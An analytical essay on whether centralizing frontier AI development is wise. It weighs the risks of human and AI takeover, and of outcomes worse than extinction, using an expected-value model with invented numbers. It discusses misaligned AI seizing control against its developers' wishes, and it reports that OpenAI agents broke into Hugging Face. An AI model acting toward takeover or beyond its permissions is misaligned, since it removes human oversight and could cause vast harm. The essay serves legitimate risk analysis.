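# Outcomes worse than extinction and the choice to centralize AI development

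## The choice to centralize AI development and the outcomes at stake

Centralizing AI development means merging work on the most capable AI systems, called frontier systems, into one project, or very few, under a single authority. That authority could be a national government, an international body or a company. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, currently develop these systems in competition with one another.

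Some people want centralization because a lone project would have no competitors, and so less reason to skimp on safety, and because one project is easier to guard against theft than several. Others fear it because whoever ran the project might gain power that nobody else could check. Both may be right, since centralization could make it less likely that humans lose control of AI systems but more likely that a few people gain control over everyone else.

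### Proposals in late 2026

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about three ways the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might end. The Information first reported this in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Its report was based on accounts from two people with knowledge of the meeting, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). OpenAI has not published the three scenarios as a strategy.

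Altman leaned towards an international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), it would audit the most powerful systems before release and control how much computing power the world uses, while developers would stay separate.

The "Demis plan", named after Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, would fully centralize AI development by merging the leading laboratories into one organization resembling CERN, the European centre for nuclear research. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, this consortium would supply frontier models to the participating nations. The rationale is that competition leads laboratories to release ever stronger systems without enough safety controls, and a merger would end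 that competition.

Altman called the remaining scenario the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, one developer builds a system that can improve itself, pulls far ahead of the rest of the industry and cuts its rivals off from the chips they need. The world ends up with a single project without a merger. Altman called this scenario "terrible". Infobae reported that OpenAI intends to decide within a year which path to back. Altman told his staff that the company must not lose ground to competitors in the meantime.

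The cooperation that governments and companies have begun is much looser than a merger. The nearest thing to a government-led project is the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science with AI and high-performance computing. Its launch in late 2025 drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project, but the companies involved provide access to their models without handing over their development. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports commitments of more than $5 billion from around 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from industry, which includes computing power and model access. Infobae puts the investment tied to OpenAI's Stargate infrastructure plan alone at $500 billion. Both chambers of Congress also rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office.

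Tam's legal briefing *United States* (November 2026) describes a federal government that favours voluntary, industry-led safeguards, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while bipartisan bills to require audits and shutdown mechanisms have not yet become law. Leading developers signed the accord in September, each agreeing to let outside evaluators work inside its laboratories. By then, OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and over 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", by the count in Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). The column also mentions that the companies asked for an exemption from antitrust law, a request it calls dubious. Competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, so even a modest joint slowdown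 may need the government's permission.

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with other developers on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the laboratories first wanted federal oversight but then took as their model FINRA, the private body through which American brokers regulate themselves. They hope to launch the new body around the turn of the year. Meta and Nvidia object that it would shield the three biggest laboratories from smaller competitors, which is a commercial version of the concern about concentrated power.

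Two further proposals concern speed. Huxiu reported that Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI research, arguing that AI systems that automate research could advance capabilities faster than safety governance can follow. OpenAI went further on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. They prefer to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

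In the same essay, Altman and Brockman also argue against centralization, writing that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them as wanting an industry in which many companies succeed and none is "the sole winner". OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in that position, though this does not make it wrong.

Outside the industry, the positions are further apart. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted with. Adam Thierer had argued the opposite in June. His R Street Institute piece, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that every big technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety, and that AI is only the latest example. Others oppose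 both approaches. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

Full centralization was a serious option by the end of November 2026, and the head of a leading laboratory had presented it to his staff, but the practical steps pointed towards coordination among separate companies. The two can be hard to distinguish, because an inspectorate that rationed the world's computing power would concentrate a great deal of authority in one place while leaving every laboratory its own name and staff.

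### Human takeover and AI takeover

In a 14 September post, Altman wrote that AI progress could go very badly if humans lost control of the future to AI or if power became concentrated in a single person or company (summarized in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). Both dangers have more severe forms.

In a **human takeover**, one person or a small group uses AI to gain lasting, effectively unchecked control of the world. Past dictators' control ended when they died, and could end sooner because they needed soldiers, police and clerks who could desert or rebel. A ruler whose AI systems did all that work would depend on far fewer people. In an **AI takeover**, misaligned AI systems gain the same kind of control against their developers' intentions. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its developers meant to give it.

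There is no base rate for either outcome, so estimates of their likelihood are matters of opinion. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field that works on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed those due to attend. Fifty-nine people agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%.

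This is not good evidence of what experts in general believe, because people who work full-time on extinction risk have mostly already decided that the risk is large, as the organizers said. One critic thought the guest list was even narrower than that, and guessed that it covered perhaps 30% of the thinking on AI safety.

The question also combines outcomes that should be considered separately. Some respondents counted any loss of human control as disempowerment, while others did not count it if human preferences still shaped the future. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this need not make the future bad. The 25% figure therefore does not measure the chance of an AI takeover or of a human takeover.

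Of the same 59 respondents, 43 favoured more or much more effort on human takeover, while the average answer on AI takeover leaned very slightly towards less. These answers reflect how neglected respondents thought each problem was, not how probable. Some had read memos arguing for concern about human takeover before they answered, though the organizers doubted that this had swayed many.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

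The survey question does not distinguish extinction from a world of torment, and neither does the field's standard term, "existential risk." The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world of torment would meet the second condition.

Bostrom also sorted risks on a grid, with scope (how many people a risk affects) on one axis and severity on the other. A later version of the grid included a "hellish" degree of severity, beyond "terminal", but Bostrom put no concrete outcome in it. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, filled the gap. This is their simplified grid:

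| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Human extinction | A global hellscape |
| Personal | A stolen car | Death | Long torture, then death |

The bottom row is easier to accept. Sotala and Gloor cite a study in which most severely ill hospital patients rated conditions such as incontinence or relying on a feeding tube as worse than death, and they point to people who have chosen euthanasia where it is legal. The top row applies the same idea to a civilization by analogy. If some lives are worse than not living at all, a world made up of such lives can be worse than no world.

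An **s-risk**, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, whether or not anyone intends it. Sotala and Gloor use a definition that requires severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The future may be large enough to contain that much suffering. They cite one estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and another that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. Both estimates are speculative, but if they are even roughly right, the misery of a tiny fraction of those lives would exceed all the misery in history.

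An s-risk need not be worse than extinction, however. Score a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and a life never lived as 0, which is the simple calculus that Sotala and Gloor use for illustration. A future with 10³⁵ happy people and 10²⁵ wretched ones contains an astronomical amount of suffering, and yet there are ten billion happy lives for every wretched one. Many people would still prefer it to an empty universe. On this calculus a future falls below extinction only when the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones over the whole of time. It can also fall below extinction without being astronomical, as a permanent tyranny confined to Earth might. (Yudkowsky has his own term, "hyperexistential risk", for the danger of outcomes worse than extinction.)

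### Deliberate, instrumental and incidental suffering

Suffering on a large scale can come about in three ways, and they differ in what the people or systems in charge are after.

**Deliberate suffering** is suffering that someone wants others to endure. A sadist enjoys it. A zealot or an avenger may take no pleasure in it but believe that the victims deserve to suffer and that their punishment should continue even if it deters no one.

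**Instrumental suffering** is inflicted to achieve a further goal. For example, a regime might torture dissidents to keep others quiet. In a conflict between two powers, one can threaten to torment victims the other cares about in order to extract concessions.

**Incidental suffering** is a by-product of pursuing some other goal. Factory farmers, for example, want to produce meat cheaply, and their methods cause animals pain. Similarly, an AI system with no concern for suffering might create vast numbers of minds as workers, or simulate whole populations for research, without noticing that some of them were in agony.

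These motives can overlap, since a ruler may begin using terror as policy and come to enjoy it. The difference in aim still matters because it affects how much suffering a ruler causes with a given amount of resources. An indifferent ruler causes suffering only as a side effect of pursuing something else, and would switch to a painless method if it used fewer resources. A ruler who uses terror needs only enough of it to secure obedience, and never has to carry out a threat that works. A ruler who aims at suffering itself has no such limit, and can use every additional resource to increase the number of victims or make their suffering more intense or longer. Such a ruler would also have reason to prevent victims from escaping, including through death.

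Suppose, using invented numbers, that an indifferent ruler runs the world so that 1% of its resources sustain suffering minds, at an intensity of 1. A cruel ruler with the same resources devotes half of them to suffering, at an intensity of 100. The indifferent ruler produces 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 units of suffering and the cruel ruler produces 0.5 × 100 = 50 units, or 5,000 times as much. This comparison doesn't account for how likely each outcome is. Incidental suffering would still make up more of the expected total if it were more than 5,000 times as likely as deliberate cruelty, and many people who work on s-risks worry about it.

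Deliberate suffering is the kind to examine first when considering centralization, because it is the most extreme outcome that a change of ruler could bring. A **cruel outcome** is a lasting future that is worse than extinction and in which those in control inflict suffering because suffering is what they want. A human ruler or a misaligned AI might bring one about, though neither seems likely to. But centralization may lower the chance that an AI takes control while raising the chance that a person does, and if one of them is much more prone to cruelty, that shift changes the probability of a cruel outcome. Does this small chance count for or against centralizing AI development, and is it ever enough to decide the choice?

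## How a small chance of a cruel outcome changes the calculation

An unlikely outcome can decide a choice if it is bad enough. The standard way to compare options is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 is as bad as losing $10 for certain.

Applying this to centralization requires a value and a probability for each way the future might go, and nobody knows these numbers well. Writing out the calculation is still worthwhile because some of the unknowns matter far more than others. The research organization Forethought came close to doing so in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which tentatively concluded that centralizing Western AI development would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The paper added that this conclusion could be wrong if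 the harm from AI takeover, weighted by its probability, was large enough to outweigh the harm from concentrated power. Forethought's researchers doubted that it was, but said they "haven't modeled it out".

### What a takeover would cost

A simple model has seven inputs. Let *h* be the probability of a human takeover and *a* the probability of an AI takeover, and assume that a future with neither is an ordinary good one. Extinction has a value of 0, an ordinary good future +1 and a cruel outcome −K. If K is 100, a cruel outcome is a hundred times as far below extinction as a good future is above it. People disagree about how large K should be.

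Most takeovers would probably not end in deliberate cruelty. Let v_h and v_a be the values of a non-cruel takeover by humans and by AI, respectively, on a scale where 0 is as bad as extinction and 1 is harmless in the long run. Let s_h be the probability that a human takeover has a cruel outcome, and s_a the probability that an AI takeover does.

A human takeover then has a probability of 1 − s_h of being worth v_h, and a probability of s_h of being worth −K. Its expected value is (1 − s_h)v_h − s_h·K. Subtracting this from the +1 of an ordinary good future gives the expected loss per human takeover, L_h. The loss per AI takeover, L_a, works the same way:

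L_h = 1 − (1 − s_h)v_h + s_h·K

L_a = 1 − (1 − s_a)v_a + s_a·K

The last term in each line is the harm from possible cruelty, and everything before it is the harm from losing control of the future to a ruler who is not cruel.

These values and probabilities are conditional on a takeover having happened, which makes them harder to estimate than the character of an average person or AI system. Davidson (2025) points out in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that someone who seizes the world is probably less moral than most people, and that if an AI system does so, its training has at least partly failed. But he distinguishes between failing to instill a willingness to stay under human control and failing to instill good values. A takeover would be strong evidence of the first failure but only moderate evidence of the second, so an AI system could take over and still produce a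 future with considerable value.

In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong version recalled that several people had considered the question before and concluded the opposite. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says an AI takeover might leave humanity alive but would probably make the future much less good, which offers some support for a low v_a, though not necessarily for 0.

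### The exchange rate between the two risks

Since a future without a takeover is worth 1, the expected value of the whole future is 1 minus the expected losses:

Expected value = 1 − h·L_h − a·L_a

Centralization, if it works as its supporters hope, lowers *a* and raises *h*. The fall in *a* saves L_a for every unit of probability it removes, and the rise in *h* costs L_h for every unit it adds. Centralization is worth it when the saving is larger than the cost, which is the case when

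(fall in a) / (rise in h) > L_h / L_a

The right-hand side is the exchange rate, the number of percentage points by which centralization must reduce AI-takeover risk to justify each percentage point it adds to human-takeover risk.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a human takeover without cruelty is worth half as much as an ordinary good future (v_h = 0.5) and an AI takeover without cruelty is as bad as extinction (v_a = 0). If the chance of cruelty is 1% under a human ruler and 0.1% under an AI, the losses are L_h = 0.505 + 0.01K and L_a = 1 + 0.001K.

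| K | Loss per human takeover | Loss per AI takeover | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 55 | 1.055 | 1.055 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.505 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.505 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 100.505 | 11 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 1,000.505 | 101 | 9.9 |

In the top row, a cruel outcome counts as no worse than extinction. An AI takeover is then about twice as bad as a human one, so removing one percentage point of AI-takeover risk justifies adding nearly two points of human-takeover risk. At K = 55 the two are equally bad. At K = 1,000 a human takeover is worse, and it takes a cut of more than five points in AI-takeover risk to offset one added point of human-takeover risk. The rows differ only in how bad the cruel outcome is assumed to be. Its probability stays at 1% after a human takeover and 0.1% after an AI takeover.

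The exchange rate never rises above 10, however. At K = 100,000, the loss per human takeover is 1,000 from possible cruelty and 0.505 from everything else, while the loss per AI takeover is 100 from possible cruelty and 1 from everything else. As K grows, the other losses matter less and the rate approaches (s_h·K) / (s_a·K). The Ks cancel, leaving s_h/s_a, which here is 1% divided by 0.1%, or 10.

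Two people who agree that K is enormous therefore don't need to agree on its exact size. If one puts it at 100,000 and the other at 10 million, their exchange rates will be 9.9 and just under 10. They don't need to agree about ordinary takeovers either. If v_a is 0.5 instead of 0, as someone sympathetic to Davidson might say, the exchange rate at K = 0 doubles to about 1, but the limit is still 10. They do need to know how many times likelier cruelty is under a human ruler than under an AI, which is a ratio of two small probabilities that nobody has measured.

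### A worked example

Forethought's researchers describe why centralization might raise *h*. A single project could keep its most advanced systems to itself because it would have no competitors. If someone secretly trained those systems for personal loyalty, fewer outside experts would be able to detect it. The project would also be closer to the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

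Suppose, again with invented numbers, that centralization raises the risk of human takeover from 5% to 7% and lowers the risk of AI takeover from 10% to 6% by easing the pressure to skimp on safety. The other inputs stay the same.

| | Separate projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| Human takeover | 5% | 7% |
| AI takeover | 10% | 6% |
| No takeover | 85% | 87% |
| Cruel outcome under a human | 0.050% | 0.070% |
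| Cruel outcome under an AI | 0.010% | 0.006% |
| Cruel outcome in total | 0.060% | 0.076% |

Centralization makes a cruel outcome more likely, even though it makes takeover less likely overall. It lowers the chance of AI takeover by four percentage points and raises the chance of human takeover by two, so the total chance of takeover falls by two points. But cruelty is ten times as likely under human takeover as under AI takeover.

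If we ignore cruelty by setting K to 0, centralizing gains 0.04 × 1 = 0.040 from the lower AI risk and loses 0.02 × 0.505 = 0.010 from the higher human risk. The net gain is 0.030, or 3% of the value of an ordinary good future. At K = 1,000, the gain is 0.04 × 2 = 0.080 and the loss is 0.02 × 10.505 = 0.210, which leaves a net loss of 0.130.

For any K, the net gain from centralizing is about 0.030 − 0.00016K. The 0.00016 is the rise in the total chance of cruelty, from 0.060% to 0.076%, or about 1 in 6,250. The gain reaches zero at a K of about 187. The exchange rate there is exactly 2, the same as the number of points that centralization takes off AI takeover for each point it adds to human takeover. This calculation favours centralizing only when K is below about 187, because at higher values the 1-in-6,250 rise in the chance of cruelty outweighs everything else in it.

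The same reasoning can support centralization just as strongly if the two probabilities are swapped, so that cruelty has a 0.1% chance after a human takeover and a 1% chance after an AI takeover. Someone might believe this if they expected misaligned AI systems to be hostile, or to come out of training with a distorted version of human values. Centralizing then lowers the total chance of a cruel outcome from 0.105% to 0.067%. The gain from centralizing is 0.030 if cruelty is ignored and 0.410 at K = 1,000, and it keeps growing with K. As K grows, the exchange rate falls towards 0.1, so that removing one percentage point of AI-takeover risk would justify adding nearly ten points of human-takeover risk.

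A large K is therefore a reason to choose whichever option has the lower total chance of a cruel outcome, h·s_h + a·s_a, which is not necessarily the decentralized one. In this example, centralization removes two points of AI risk for each point of human risk it adds, so it raises the total only if cruelty is more than twice as likely under a human ruler as under an AI.

The closer the totals are, the larger K must be before this rule determines the choice. If s_a were 0.4% instead of 0.1%, centralizing would raise the total chance of cruelty only from 0.090% to 0.094%. K would then have to be about 750, instead of 187, to turn the decision against centralizing.

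### When centralization changes the ruler

In the calculation so far, centralization changes only how likely each kind of takeover is. It might also change who ends up in charge. *AI centralization and the One Ring* compares a dominant AI organization to the ring of absolute power in Tolkien's novels, and suggests that such a powerful organization may attract people who want to control it. If those people are crueller than the ones who would otherwise have seized power, centralization raises s_h as well as *h*.

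The rise in s_h can matter more than the rise in *h*, because it applies to all human takeovers and not just the extra ones. If the chance of cruelty under a human ruler is 1% with separate projects but 1.5% with a single project, the total chance of a cruel outcome after centralization is 7% × 1.5% + 6% × 0.1% = 0.111%, nearly double the 0.060% without it. The K at which centralizing stops being worthwhile drops from 187 to about 58.

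A single project might instead lower s_h, the chance that a human ruler turns out cruel, by screening its leaders, dividing authority among them and letting outsiders inspect its systems. If s_h fell to 0.7%, the total would be 0.055%, slightly less than with separate projects, even though human takeover would still be more likely. Centralizing would then be the better choice at every K. The break-even point is an s_h of about 0.77%, so lowering s_h by less than a quarter would cancel the effect of two extra percentage points of takeover risk.

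Changing s_a makes less difference with these inputs. Even if centralization removed any chance that an AI takeover would be cruel, human takeovers alone would contribute 0.070%, which is still above 0.060%.

If centralization changes s_h or s_a, the exchange rate is no longer enough to choose between the options, because it is valid only when the loss from each kind of takeover is the same with or without centralization. The only way to compare the options is then to calculate the expected loss, h·L_h + a·L_a, for each one using its own probabilities, and choose the option with the smaller result.

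### Guessed inputs

The total chances of cruelty in the example differ by only 0.016 percentage points, while the middle half of the estimates in the February 2026 summit survey spanned 36 points. An error that would be trivial in most forecasts can therefore change which option has the lower total chance of cruelty.

This can easily happen when s_a is uncertain, because even a theory someone considers probably false can change the result. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the chance of cruelty under an AI is 0.1%, but gives a 10% chance to a more pessimistic theory on which it is 5%. Their overall estimate should be the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, almost six times the figure they think is right. With s_h still at 1%, cruelty is 1.7 times as likely under a human as under an AI. Because this ratio is less than 2, centralizing lowers the total chance of cruelty from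 0.109% to 0.105%, and a large K counts in favour of centralizing.

The assumed changes in *h* and *a* are no more certain. Forethought's researchers doubt that centralizing would reduce the risk of AI takeover by much. They expect China to respond to a single American project by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal American models, and they think regulation could curb the worst effects of competition between Western companies. If centralization lowered the risk of AI takeover by only one percentage point and raised the risk of human takeover by two, it would be very slightly harmful even with K at 0. If it intensified the race with China enough to raise both risks, there would be no trade-off, and so no need for an exchange rate. The researchers also put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many in the field estimate and leaves less risk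 for centralization to remove.

At small values of K, effects unrelated to takeover can matter too. Forethought's researchers worry that a single project would give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI and reduce the variety of futures that people could explore. Suppose this made an ordinary good future worth 0.98 instead of 1. Centralization has an 87% chance of avoiding a takeover, so the expected loss would be about 0.017, more than half of the 0.030 that centralizing gained when cruelty was ignored. At K = 1,000, the same loss would be minor.

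### Correlated risks

The formula treats *h* and *a* as separate quantities, but both depend on how well alignment works. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a person needs a reasonably well-aligned AI to take over the world with it, because an AI that ignores its operator cannot reliably carry out the operator's plans. Better alignment therefore makes AI takeover less likely but can make human misuse more likely. They think many current alignment techniques have this effect, since methods that make a model follow good instructions can also make it follow bad ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that learning that a misaligned AI is unlikely to take over may be a reason to expect more catastrophic misuse.

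Suppose, as an extreme case, that alignment has an 80% chance of working. If it works, only humans can take over, and centralization raises the risk that they do from 6.25% to 8.75%. If it fails, only AI systems can take over, and centralization lowers that risk from 50% to 30%. Weighted by the probability of each case, these figures match the running example, in which *h* rises from 5% to 7% and *a* falls from 10% to 6%. Anyone who has to decide now, without further evidence, therefore gets the same answer as before.

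Centralization is purely harmful if alignment works and purely beneficial if it fails, so the choice depends on how confident one is in alignment. If cruelty is ignored, centralizing is worthwhile unless the chance that alignment works is above about 94%. At K = 1,000, that threshold falls to about 60%. Progress in alignment research would therefore weaken the case for centralizing, and there may be good reason to wait for more evidence or to make any merger reversible.

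Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung stress that alignment comes in degrees and that the trade-off is not inevitable. AI systems with limited goals, or systems that take everyone's interests into account, might lower one risk without raising the other. But partial alignment could also raise both *h* and *a*, if AI systems were obedient enough for someone to cause a catastrophe with them but still unreliable enough to take over.

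A human takeover might also lead to an AI takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish an AI whose goals match a person's now from one whose goals will keep matching as that person's goals change. A ruler who seized power with the first kind could later lose it to the AI. Avoiding an AI takeover would not remove the danger from people. *Against racing to AGI* notes that catastrophic misuse could happen long after the first very capable systems appear. If the four percentage points taken off the chance of AI takeover were all eventually added to the chance of human takeover, *h* would rise to 9%, and the K at which centralizing stops being worthwhile would drop from 187 to 55.

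Another correlation affects s_h itself. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In one, institutions are strong, human takeover has a probability of 2%, and the chance that the resulting ruler is cruel is 0.2%. In the other, institutions are weak and the figures are 8% and 1.8%. Multiplying the average risk of takeover (5%) by the average chance of cruelty (1%) gives a 0.050% probability of a cruel human takeover. The true figure is 0.074%, because most takeovers happen in the world where rulers are more likely to be cruel. The right value of s_h is therefore about 1.5%, the average weighted by how likely takeover is in each world.

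### An equally extreme good outcome

The rule also depends on no good outcome being as extreme as the cruel one. If the best case is worth +1 and the worst case −1,000, only the worst case can dominate the calculation when it is unlikely. But a future that could contain enormous suffering might also contain enormous happiness, and some people would value the best possible future far more than an ordinary good one.

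Suppose that 1% of futures without a takeover are extraordinarily good, worth +K, and that no takeover leads to such a future. In the running example, centralizing raises the chance of avoiding any takeover from 85% to 87%, so it raises the chance of an extraordinarily good future from 0.85% to 0.87%. Centralizing also adds 0.016 percentage points to the chance of a cruel outcome, but this is less than the 0.02 points it adds to the chance of an extraordinarily good one, so centralizing is the better choice at every K.

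Someone who thinks that no happiness could make up for extreme suffering would reject the assumption that the best outcome is as good as the worst is bad, and would go back to minimizing the chance of cruelty. Others would object to using expected value here at all, because it lets such small probabilities settle the matter in either direction. Anyone who does use it and gives both extremes equal weight would compare the options by the chance of an extremely good future minus the chance of a cruel one. This depends on how likely a human ruler, an AI or a world without a takeover would be to produce something extraordinarily good, and those probabilities are at least as hard to estimate as s_h and s_a.

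## How bad the worst outcomes are compared with extinction

K can be expressed as a gamble. Someone with a K of 1,000 would be indifferent between certain extinction and a gamble with a 1-in-1,001 chance of a cruel future and a good future otherwise. At a K of 187, where centralizing stopped being the better choice in the running example, the break-even chance is 1 in 188. Few people have a firm opinion about such gambles, so it helps to calculate K from quantities that are easier to argue about.

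### Resources spent on suffering

Let *f* be the share of resources that a ruler spends on causing suffering. Let *r* be the badness of the worst suffering relative to the goodness of the happiness that an ordinary good future would get from the same resources. If everything else goes well, the world is worth (1 − f) − f·r. A cruel outcome is worth −K, so

K = f·r − (1 − f)

The world is worse than extinction only if K is above 0, which means that f must exceed 1/(1 + r). Some illustrative values:

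| r | Share of resources above which the world is worse than extinction | Value of the world if 1% goes to torment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.98 |
| 10 | 9.1% | +0.89 |
| 100 | 0.99% | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | −9.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | −99.01 |

If a ruler torments 1% of an otherwise good world, the world is almost as good as before when r is 1, but nine times as far below extinction as a good future is above it when r is 1,000. K can't exceed r, even if the ruler spends all resources on causing suffering, so a K of 187 requires an r of at least 187. If r is 1,000, the ruler must spend almost 19% of all resources on causing suffering to reach that K.

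A tyrant might not run the rest of the world well. If everyone else's life were neutral, neither good nor bad, any cruelty would make the world worse than extinction. With f at 1% and r at 10, the world would be worth −0.10 instead of +0.89. But assuming neutral lives for everyone else adds at most 1 to K, so it cannot make K large on its own.

### How far ordinary good futures fall short

The ratio *r* equals *w*/*g*, where *w* is the badness of the worst suffering relative to the best happiness that the same resources could produce, and *g* is the value of an ordinary good future as a share of the value of the best possible future.

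If happiness and suffering weigh equally, w is 1. If an ordinary good future is also close to the best possible, g is nearly 1 and K is at most about 1. A 1% chance of cruelty after a human takeover then adds a negligible 0.01 to the loss from that takeover. K is large only if extreme suffering far outweighs happiness or ordinary good futures fall far short of the best.

The philosopher William MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025) argues that humanity could avoid catastrophe and still fall far short of the best it could achieve. In one of its essays, *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. They then consider a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all free and very happy, with no war and hardly any animal suffering.

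If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, this utopia achieves a tiny fraction of the value possible. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would be worth one 20-billionth of the best future. The best uses of resources may also produce far more value per unit than typical ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill add a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, because a low score on any one factor makes the whole product low.

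*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model leaves out futures of negative value, which would be easy to produce. The model can therefore support a small g, but it cannot show how bad a cruel outcome would be. A small g also doesn't mean that ordinary good futures are bleak. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that today's world without any of its harm and pain might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

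Moorhouse and MacAskill also give illustrative values for three moral views. Dividing their figures by the value of common-sense utopia, which can stand in for an ordinary good future, gives K for a ruler who brings about the worst feasible future:

| Moral view | Common-sense utopia | Worst feasible future | K | Best future, as a multiple of an ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.0001 | −1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
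| Limits on both | 0.8 | −1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Limit on good only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 12,500 | 1.25 |

K is about equally large in the top and bottom rows, but for different reasons. In the top row, suffering weighs no more than happiness, and K is large only because common-sense utopia achieves so little of what is possible. In the bottom row, common-sense utopia is already close to the best future, and K is large because there is no limit to how bad a future can be.

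The K of 10,000 in the top row also requires a ruler who searches for the most efficient forms of suffering and devotes nearly all resources to them. If ordinary happy lives are an inefficient way to create value, then ordinary tortured lives are probably an inefficient way to create disvalue. A ruler who tormented people in familiar ways might cause only a ten-thousandth of the suffering that the same resources could produce, which would bring r back to about 1.

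### When the best futures offset the worst

If K is large because ordinary futures fall far short of the best possible one, the best future is also worth many ordinary good futures. It is 1/g times as good as an ordinary good future, while a cruel outcome is about f·w/g times as bad as an ordinary good future is good. The cruel outcome is therefore about f·w times as bad as the best future is good, whatever the value of g.

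Suppose, again with invented numbers, that w is 1 and a cruel ruler spends everything on the worst suffering. Raising the chance of the best future by one percentage point then offsets a one-point rise in the chance of a cruel outcome, however small g is. In the running example, centralizing was better at every K when 1% of futures without a takeover were extraordinarily good. The break-even share of such futures is 0.8%.

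It is unclear whether 0.8% is a low bar. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a mostly great future as one at least half as good as the best. They call a moral view "fussy" if, on that view, such a future has less than about a 1% chance when nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes. They conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy, but leave open whether deliberation or compromise could still steer society to a mostly great future.

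Near-best futures do less to offset the worst outcomes if suffering weighs more than happiness. At a w of 10, they would have to make up 8% of futures without a takeover to offset them. Above a w of 125, even 100% would not be enough. A large K is therefore much stronger evidence against a risky option if it comes from the moral weight of suffering than if it comes from a small g.

### The moral weight of suffering

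Classical utilitarians give equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering, but this leaves open how much of each a given quantity of resources could produce. Carl Shulman addressed that question in a 2012 essay, which introduced the terms hedonium and dolorium. The reference entry *Hedonium* defines hedonium as an arrangement of the universe's resources that produces as much pleasure as possible, and dolorium as one that produces as much pain as possible.

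By default, Shulman expected hedonium to yield as much pleasure per unit of energy as dolorium would yield pain. He granted that human pain may go deeper than human pleasure, since an animal loses far more offspring to a deadly injury than it gains from a single mating. But he saw no obstacle to designing minds with much more intense pleasures. If he is right, a classical utilitarian should set w at 1 for a future of designed minds. If a tyrant's victims were biological humans, they would still have any evolved skew toward pain, so r could be somewhat higher.

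Knutsson (2017) doubts that comparing the energy efficiency of pleasure and pain has a clear meaning. He imagines someone asking whether a joule of energy could produce more units of fear or of pride, which nobody could answer without knowing what a unit of either is. He also notes that equal efficiency would not imply equal intensity, since the most efficient pleasure might be mild and widespread while pain was far more intense. Even if hardware for pleasure and hardware for pain ran equally efficiently, the hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to build.

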